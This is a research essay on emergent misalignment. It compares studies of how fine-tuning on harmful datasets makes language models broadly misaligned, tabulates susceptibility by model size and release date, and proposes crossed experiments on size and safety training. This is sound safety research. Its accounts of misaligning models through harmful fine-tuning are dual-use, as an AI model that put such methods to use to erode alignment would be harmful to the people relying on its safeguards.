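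Each of the eight models was trained on 13 harmful datasets, on subjects including law, finance, car repair and flattery. Each dataset had at least 4,000 examples and was the most blatant version available. The test had 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, with items on the same subject as the training data removed. Susceptibility is the headroom share, averaged over behaviours and datasets. The column for misalignment before the attack is a plain average over the eight behaviours.

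| Model | Parameters (billions) | Released | Misaligned before the attack | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | December 2025 | 17% | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | December 2024 | 14% | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | April 2025 | 17% | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | March 2025 | 17% | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | March 2025 | 21% | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | April 2025 | 16% | 0.197 |
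| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | April 2026 | 14% | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | August 2026 | 13% | 0.001 |

Domingues and colleagues see no clear relationship with size, and the correlation between parameter count and susceptibility in their table is about −0.06. In the two same-generation pairs, susceptibility was slightly lower in the larger Qwen3 model and practically equal in the two Gemma 3 models. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the small Qwen3 difference could be chance.

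The two newest models were the least affected. Without Ministral, susceptibility falls almost linearly with release date (r = −0.98). With Ministral, which is the third newest and by far the most susceptible, the correlation is only −0.35. Whether newer models look safer therefore depends on one model out of eight. There is reason to doubt the results at both ends of the susceptibility range, since Ministral lost a lot of general ability and the attack may have missed much of Qwen3.8-27B.

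Even if the trend with date is real, it doesn't show what caused it. Newer models of a given size are more capable, have had newer kinds of safety training, and may have been pretrained on discussions of emergent misalignment or even on the test questions.

Models that were more misaligned before the attack tended to be slightly more susceptible (r = 0.37), which doesn't support the idea that better-aligned models are more fragile. Coupling can't explain this, because it would push the correlation negative. But with eight models the interval runs from −0.45 to 0.85, so this is weak evidence either way.

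### How far the studies disagree

The third study, Dickson (2025), found no significant size trend between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of −0.63 between size and misalignment (p = 0.07), figures that imply nine models, and conclude that the larger models were less misaligned. But they also say that Dickson's measure runs in the opposite direction, which would normally reverse that conclusion, so the direction is uncertain. The study had only a 49% chance of detecting the effect it was looking for, and misalignment rates were low in every model. According to Domingues and colleagues, Dickson also found that the rate depends heavily on the required answer format.

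| Study and attack | Models | Largest model (billions of parameters) | Correlation of size with susceptibility | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein, insecure code | 13 | 671 | 0.67 | 0.19 to 0.89 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, medical advice | 12 | 671 | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, insecure code, models below 200 billion | 9 | 120 | 0.32 | −0.44 to 0.81 |
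| Dickson, open models | 9 | 32 | −0.63 (direction uncertain) | −0.91 to 0.06 |
| EMERGE, average of 13 datasets | 8 | 70 | −0.06 | −0.74 to 0.67 |

The intervals treat models as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The studies' results conflict less than their headline claims. EMERGE tested no model above 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein's data show no clear trend for insecure code below 200 billion. EMERGE's interval is also wide enough to include a correlation of 0.67. The claim that very large models are more susceptible is based on DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o, and neither of the other studies tested a model that large.

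The medical result is much stronger, which makes it harder to reconcile with EMERGE. Schreiber and Goldstein averaged scores on sentence completions, while Domingues and colleagues removed every test item about health when the training data was medical. Schreiber and Goldstein also included base checkpoints and mixture-of-experts models, which EMERGE leaves out. Running the EMERGE tests on Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 medical models would be the quickest way to find out which difference matters.

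### Fitting a more reliable regression

1. Choose the families before seeing any results, and include only families with at least three sizes. Their capability ranges should overlap, so that capability and family aren't nearly the same variable.
2. Measure capability with benchmarks on every model before the attack, and keep parameter count and release date as separate columns.
3. Use the excess over a benign control as the outcome. If the change matters too, regress the final score on the starting score.
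4. Average the repeated runs of each model, so that each model appears once.
5. Fit the line three ways: with all models pooled, with a constant for each family, and with separate slopes within and across families. Report all three, because the gaps between them show how much the answer depends on comparing developers.
6. Repeat the fit with each family left out in turn. For a margin of error, resample whole families instead of single models or answers.

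Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 independent models, and more if some belong to the same family. There are enough open models, but few families have members above 200 billion parameters, where the size effect seems to be. Resampling also works badly with only a handful of families. With four, leaving out one family at a time shows whether the result depends on one developer, but it doesn't give a trustworthy confidence interval.

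## Crossing size with safety training, and whether the causes can be separated

A regression is limited to the models that developers chose to release, and few of those are large and lightly aligned. A researcher can make such models by repeating the single-size safety series at several sizes, so that models of each size receive every amount of safety training. This factorial experiment directly tests whether safety training affects large models differently from small ones.

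### The runs

1. Choose base checkpoints from one family at sizes very roughly tenfold apart, such as the 0.5-, 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.
2. Train copies of each on 0, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 safety examples, mixed with enough harmless instruction data to keep the total the same.
3. Repeat step 2 with three random seeds.
4. Fine-tune every resulting model twice on harmful data and twice on matched benign data.
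5. Compute the excess misalignment for each combination of size and amount.

| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 3 sizes × 4 amounts × 3 seeds | 36 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 36 models × 2 seeds | 72 |
| Benign fine-tuning | 36 models × 2 seeds | 72 |
| Total | | 180 |

Models of different sizes can learn different amounts from the same safety data, so the researcher needs to compare them both when they have had equal data and when they have learned roughly the same amount. Canale's trend for risky answers implies that a model ten times larger needs about 30% as many examples. The grid therefore includes a 72-billion-parameter model with 3,000 examples and a 7-billion-parameter model with 10,000, which should be about equally well aligned.

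### The smallest interaction the runs can detect

The interaction is a gap between two gaps:

interaction = (large heavy − large light) − (small heavy − small light)

Each of the four numbers is an excess, the harmful average minus the benign one, so the interaction combines eight noisy averages. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ and each average uses n runs, the standard error of the interaction is σ√(8/n). The effect of size, averaged over the two levels of safety training, has a standard error of σ√(2/n), so measuring the interaction equally precisely takes four times as many runs. Medical researchers have the same problem, and *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* notes that many studies designed to find main effects were too small to study interactions.

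The true interaction has to be about 2.8 standard errors for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The table assumes σ is 5 percentage points.

| Runs in each average | Fine-tuning runs for four cells | Smallest detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 23 points |
| 6 | 48 | 16 points |
| 10 | 80 | 13 points |
| 25 | 200 | 8 points |

The 180-run plan puts six runs in each average, so it could detect an interaction of about 16 points. This estimate is optimistic because pairs of attack runs share one safety-trained model and aren't fully independent. If the effects grow in even steps, using all twelve cells of the grid instead of the four corners shrinks the standard error by only about 5%. The other cells show whether the effects do grow evenly, but most of the extra seeds should go to the corners.

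The number of runs needed depends most on σ, which a small pilot study estimates poorly. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed only in their random seed, and their scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With three runs, the 95% interval for that figure is 2.3 to 27.7. Detecting an 8-point interaction would take about 150 fine-tuning runs if σ is 4.4, about 40 if it is 2.3 and about 6,000 if it is 27.7. Ten pilot runs with the same spread would narrow the interval to about 3 to 8, but the number of runs needed could still be anywhere from 70 to 500.

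Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 11 of their 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, which gives some idea of the noise in emergent misalignment itself. The pooled standard deviation of the excess between seeds is 0.53 on their ten-point scale. With that much noise and two runs per cell, the smallest interaction a crossed experiment could detect is about 2.1 points. That is larger than the average excess of every open model they tested except the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1. The noise also varied widely between models, with the two runs differing by 1.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1's chat version and by 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

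Their base and chat pairs allow a crude test of whether the effect of post-training depends on model size. Post-training added about 1.9 points to the excess for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. The 1.8-point difference is borderline, with a margin of error of at least 1.6, and the two models also differ in developer and architecture.

Resampling the test questions, a common way to get a margin of error, does not capture the variation between training runs. Nadaf points out that it holds the trained models fixed, so the interval reflects only how the result might change with other questions. Nadaf estimates the variation between runs from the models trained with several seeds and adds it to the interval for every model, including those trained only once.

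### Why a cheaper half of the design would fail

When an experiment has many factors, researchers often run a balanced selection of the combinations. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a small language model, including a different optimizer and an extra gate on the attention layers. Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two seeds each, and several small interactions appeared again with the second seed.

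The standard deviation of the noise in the loss, estimated from repeated runs, was 0.0036. A common shortcut that estimates it from a single run of each configuration had given about 0.020. With the shortcut alone, Sengupta would have dismissed one real improvement and all the interactions as noise.

But running only half the combinations mixes every interaction between two factors with an interaction among the other three, and extra seeds don't separate them. Suppose the five factors are size, safety training, harmful or benign data, the subject of the bad advice and the text layout. The excess is already a difference between harmful and benign data, so whether safety training changes it more in large models is a question about an interaction among three factors. Running half the combinations would mix that interaction with any interaction between subject and layout. It is safer to fix the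 subject and layout and run every combination of the other three.

### Four invented rates

Suppose the harmful fine-tuning produces these hypothetical rates of misaligned answers, and the benign controls all have a rate of zero.

| | Lightly aligned | Heavily aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 4% |
| Large | 10% | 20% |

From the small, lightly aligned model to the large, heavily aligned one, the rate rises by 18 points. If the developer makes the model larger first, the rate goes from 2% to 10%, and the heavier alignment training then takes it to 20%. Capability accounts for 8 of the 18 points. If the developer adds the alignment training first, the rate goes from 2% to 4%, and the larger size then takes it to 20%. Now capability accounts for 16 points. (Size stands in for capability here.)

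| Way of counting | Capability's share of the 18 points |
|---|---|
| Change capability first | 8 points (44%) |
| Change alignment training first | 16 points (89%) |
| Average the two orders | 12 points (67%) |
| Count only what capability does alone, and list the interaction separately | 8 points (44%), plus 2 for alignment training and 8 that need both |

The third row is the usual main effect in a factorial experiment. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) defines it as the average of a treatment's effects with and without the other treatment. The main effects are 12 points for size and 6 for alignment training, which add up to 18, but no change to any of these models raises the rate by 12 points. The review also defines the interaction as half the difference between the two effects, which gives 4 points where epidemiologists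 would report 8, so anyone comparing papers has to check which definition each one uses.

A change's average effect can be very different from its effect in a particular model. Sengupta's attention gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when added by itself to the plain model, but it made almost no difference on average across the selected combinations of the other changes.

A sentence such as "89% of the effect is due to capability" is therefore incomplete. It is true of the invented models if it means that capability adds 16 of the 18 points when alignment training is heavy, but someone could get 44% from the same rates by comparing lightly aligned models. The shares don't add up if the changes are reversed either. Starting from the large, heavily aligned model, lighter alignment training alone would remove 10 points and a smaller size alone would remove 16, for a total of 26 when the whole difference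 is 18. It is clearer to print the four rates and name the change, as in "In a large model, heavier alignment training doubled the rate, from 10% to 20%."

### Points and ratios

The 8-point interaction in the invented table disappears when we compare the rates as ratios. The larger size multiplies the rate by five at either level of alignment training, and the heavier alignment training doubles it at either size. On a logarithmic scale, capability therefore accounts for about 70% of the tenfold rise, whichever factor we change first.

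VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give the usual tests. With p11 for the rate when both causes are present, p00 for neither, and p10 and p01 for one of them, they are

interaction in points = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

interaction in ratios = (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01)

Here the interaction is 20 − 10 − 4 + 2 = 8 on the additive scale and (20 × 2) / (10 × 4) = 1 on the multiplicative scale, where 1 means no interaction. An interaction can even be positive on one scale and negative on the other. In a lung cancer study that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combined risk was 3 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects would predict, but only 0.78 times what multiplying them would predict.

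If two causes both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, percentage points or ratios. So a finding that capability and alignment training interact is of little use unless it specifies the scale. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both, and they prefer points for deciding where to act. For example, if a developer switched to a form of alignment training that didn't add to the risk, this would prevent 2 misaligned answers in every 100 from the small model and 10 in every 100 from the large one, although the ratio is the same for both.

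If capability and alignment training didn't interact when their effects were compared as ratios, that wouldn't show that they work through separate mechanisms. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that neither the ratio scale nor the difference scale points to a particular biological mechanism, and the same caution seems right for models.

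An interaction in ratios is also much harder to rule out, because the result depends heavily on the smallest rate. With 400 independent answers per cell, sampling error alone gives the 8-point interaction a margin of about 5 points, while the interaction in ratios could be anywhere between about 0.4 and 2.5. This experiment therefore can't support a finding of "no interaction on the ratio scale", because the 2% rate comes from only eight answers.

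If heavier alignment training protected small models but made large ones more fragile, the effect would change sign whether it was measured in points or ratios. VanderWeele and Knol call this a qualitative interaction. It would also matter most in practice, because safety results from small models would mislead developers about large ones. Establishing it requires showing both the protection in small models and the harm in large ones, which is harder than showing that the two effects differ.

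### Explaining variation and explaining a cause

Many studies describe a cause by how much of the variation it explains. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and excess misalignment, so size accounts for 45% of the variance among their 13 models. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to reading such figures as statements about causes. He rejected the claim that a trait's heritability, the share of its variance that genes account for, shows how far a change in environment could alter the trait.

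Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one man only makes the mortar while his partner does the laying, measuring their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick makes no sense. Geneticists avoided this difficulty by asking about differences between individuals, but he argues that this changed the question. The share of variance that goes to each cause depends on which individuals are in the population.

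The four invented rates show the same thing. The table gives the share of variance in misalignment that each factor explains in three imaginary surveys. The effects are the same in all three surveys, and only the mix of models differs.

| Models in the survey | Size | Alignment training | Interaction | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from the four cells | 73% | 18% | 8% | 49 |
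| Nine in ten heavily aligned, half of them large | 93% | 5% | 2% | 62 |
| Nine in ten large, half of them heavily aligned | 36% | 60% | 4% | 36 |

A survey of recent commercial models would resemble the second row, because nearly all of them have had a lot of safety training. Size would account for almost all the variation, mainly because alignment training hardly varies. Lewontin also points out that removing one source of variation can increase the total. If every developer in the first survey switched to heavy alignment training, the rates would be 4% and 20%, and the variance would rise from 49 to 64.

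He makes an exception for causes that add up, since their effects are then the same in every population. Finding a small interaction in a narrow range doesn't justify assuming that causes add up, because the interaction may be larger outside that range. A crossed experiment that stops at 72 billion parameters could show no interaction even if there is one in models as large as DeepSeek-V3.1.

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. Nobody can test one human genotype in many environments, but the equivalent is easy with language models because a researcher can copy a base checkpoint exactly and train each copy differently. The crossed experiment produces a norm of reaction, and there is little reason to reduce it to percentages of variance.

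### What Ji and colleagues varied

The published work closest to a crossed experiment is Ji and colleagues' paper on elasticity (ACL 2025). To test for rebound, they trained models on examples of a good behaviour, then fine-tuned them on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The two good behaviours were continuing film reviews in a positive tone and answering questions safely. Separate scoring models rated the answers.

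| What varied | Models | Levels | Result as it increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment data | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B | 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples | Better start, faster fall, worse end |
| Model size | Qwen | 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters | Faster fall at first, slower later |
| Pretraining data | TinyLlama | 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens | Faster fall at first, slower later |

Ji and colleagues varied all three quantities, and rebound grew with each. But they don't report how model size and the amount of alignment data interact. The curve for each Qwen size averages over all four amounts of alignment data, so a reader can't tell whether 10,000 alignment examples speed up the fall more at 7 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion. The separate results presumably exist, since three sizes, four amounts and five doses of bad examples make 60 attacked models for each task. Publishing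 them would give the field its first proper table crossing model size with the amount of alignment data.

The scores of the models with more alignment data fell faster and ended lower than those of the others. The lower final scores matter more, because coupling between the starting score and the change could partly explain the faster fall but can't explain why these models finished below the others. The strong form of the alignment explanation predicts that they would.

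There are several reasons for caution. The model with 10,000 alignment examples trained ten times longer than the one with 1,000, because the smaller dataset was not padded with filler. There was also no benign control. The Qwen sizes may differ in their pretraining, and none has more than 7 billion parameters. Reversing the tone of film reviews is very different from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues' four models are a more relevant case, and there the models that started out better aligned ended up neither better aligned nor consistently worse.

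The theory doesn't clearly predict the effect of adding alignment data. If new training disturbs larger datasets less, as Ji and colleagues derive, a larger alignment dataset should be harder to disturb, but they observed the opposite. This isn't a contradiction, because the theorem compares two datasets within one model, not two models with different amounts of alignment data. Still, the theory explains why alignment is weaker than pretraining better than it explains why more alignment data would make alignment easier to disturb. Ji and colleagues leave measuring whether elasticity grows with the number of parameters to future work.

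### Are the two causes separable at all?

The causes may be hard to separate partly because the question is ambiguous. Capability affects how much a model learns from alignment training, and post-training adds capability. If the two causes overlap in this way, "raise capability and hold alignment fixed" could mean using the same safety examples, matching scores on a safety test, or matching resistance to harmful fine-tuning. That resistance is what the experiment is trying to explain.

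The choice can even create or remove the interaction. In the invented table, heavier alignment training adds 2 points to the small model's rate and 10 to the large one's. If the large model absorbs five times as much alignment from the same safety data, each absorbed unit adds 2 points in both models, and the interaction in points disappears. The four rates are the same, but the large model's bigger increase now comes from a higher dose instead of greater fragility per unit.

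A researcher can measure the effects of separate actions even if the causes can't be separated. For example, they can train a 7-billion-parameter base model on 10,000 safety examples instead of filler, then attack it. Replacing the filler changes the misalignment rate by a definite amount, and so does starting from the 72-billion-parameter base with the same data. Both effects are well defined even when one factor influences the other, but the researcher has to say which action produced each effect.

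The arithmetic still works when the developer's choices link the factors. Suppose a developer gives heavy alignment training to three quarters of its large models and a quarter of its small ones. The average rate is 17.5% for the large models and 2.5% for the small ones, a gap of 15 points. It has three parts:

- 8 points from size alone, in lightly aligned models;
- 6 points from the interaction (8 points × 75%), which operates only in the heavily aligned large models;
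- 1 point because large models get heavy alignment training more often (2 points × the 50-point difference in how often).

All three come from the four rates in the table and the developer's habits, so they can be explained despite the entanglement. But the entanglement makes them specific to that developer. Another company with the same four rates and different habits would have a different gap.

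I think the reply succeeds, but only for the effect of choosing a bigger checkpoint, which is what the experiment measures. Attributing that effect to "capability" is an interpretation. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, makes a related complaint about Lewontin's own examples, which he thinks blur the effects of genotypes and locations with the measurable factors behind them. Just as a breeder can't tell which gene to look for from knowing that one plant variety grows taller, a developer can't tell from the 72-billion-parameter model's greater fragility whether parameters, reading or reasoning skill caused it.

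To test whether capability itself makes models easier to misalign, a researcher could raise it in several ways, such as using more parameters, more pretraining text, or extra fine-tuning on mathematics, and match the resulting models on benchmark scores. If susceptibility rises by about the same amount each time, capability is a reasonable name for the cause. If it rises only with parameter count, the cause is size. Ji and colleagues ran part of such a test. They found that rebound grew with parameters and, at a fixed size, with pretraining text, but they didn't match the models on capability.

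Some combinations of model size and alignment may be impossible to produce. A very small model may never learn to recognise subtle harmful requests, however many safety examples it sees, so heavy safety training would leave it only lightly aligned. The experiment can't estimate an effect for a small, heavily aligned model in that case, and it is better to leave the cell empty than to fill it with a value extrapolated from a regression.

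### Controlling the training from the start

Researchers often use the same words for finding that a treatment works better in one group and finding that moving people into that group would make it work better. VanderWeele and Knol separate the two with the example of a randomized housing programme for homeless adults, which might work better for people with part-time jobs. Knowing this would help the organisers decide whom to enrol. It wouldn't show that finding someone a job would make the programme work better for them, because people with jobs might also have better mental health, and that could explain the difference.

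The crossed experiment has the same limit if it starts from released checkpoints. The researcher assigns the safety data but takes each size as the developer made it, and developers don't always build the sizes in a family the same way. If safety training does more damage in the 72-billion-parameter model, a company knows to be careful with that model, but size may not be the reason. Only a researcher who also controls pretraining can conclude that size changes the effect of safety training.

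*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper that makes the general case for this kind of control. It argues that most research describes finished models when it should explain the training that produced them, and that researchers should vary the training itself. It reports no experiment on susceptibility, so it supports the design but is not evidence for either explanation. Several of its arguments suggest improvements to the experiment.

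One approach is to predict before measuring, since an account based on capability hardly explains the largest models' results if it can't forecast them. Biderman and colleagues want theories that forecast a property of a large model from smaller ones, as scaling laws already do for pretraining loss. The researcher could fit the trends on the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, write down a forecast for the four 72-billion-parameter models, and only then attack those models.

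They also point out that averaging over random seeds treats the differences between seeds as noise. They cite work in which runs near the threshold for a new behaviour fall into distinct clusters. If emergent misalignment needs a minimum model size, a cell near that size might contain three runs at 0% and three at 30%, and its average of 15% would describe none of them. Plotting every run would reveal this and takes almost no extra work.

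Researchers could also vary capability by crossing safety training with several checkpoints from one pretraining run, such as those Ai2 publishes for OLMo. The number of parameters and the share that a LoRA attack changes would stay the same. Biderman and colleagues mention earlier work on memorization in which partly trained versions of a model predicted its final behaviour better than smaller, fully trained models did. Very early checkpoints might be too weak to follow instructions, so the usable range could be narrow.

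Full control takes a lot of compute. If the compute for Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs scales in proportion to the number of parameters, training one model each at 0.7, 7 and 70 billion parameters would take roughly 220,000 H100 hours, and three seeds of each would take 670,000. Dropping the largest size reduces the three-seed total to about 66,000 hours, but it moves the experiment further from the models above 200 billion parameters, which supply most of the evidence that size matters for insecure code.
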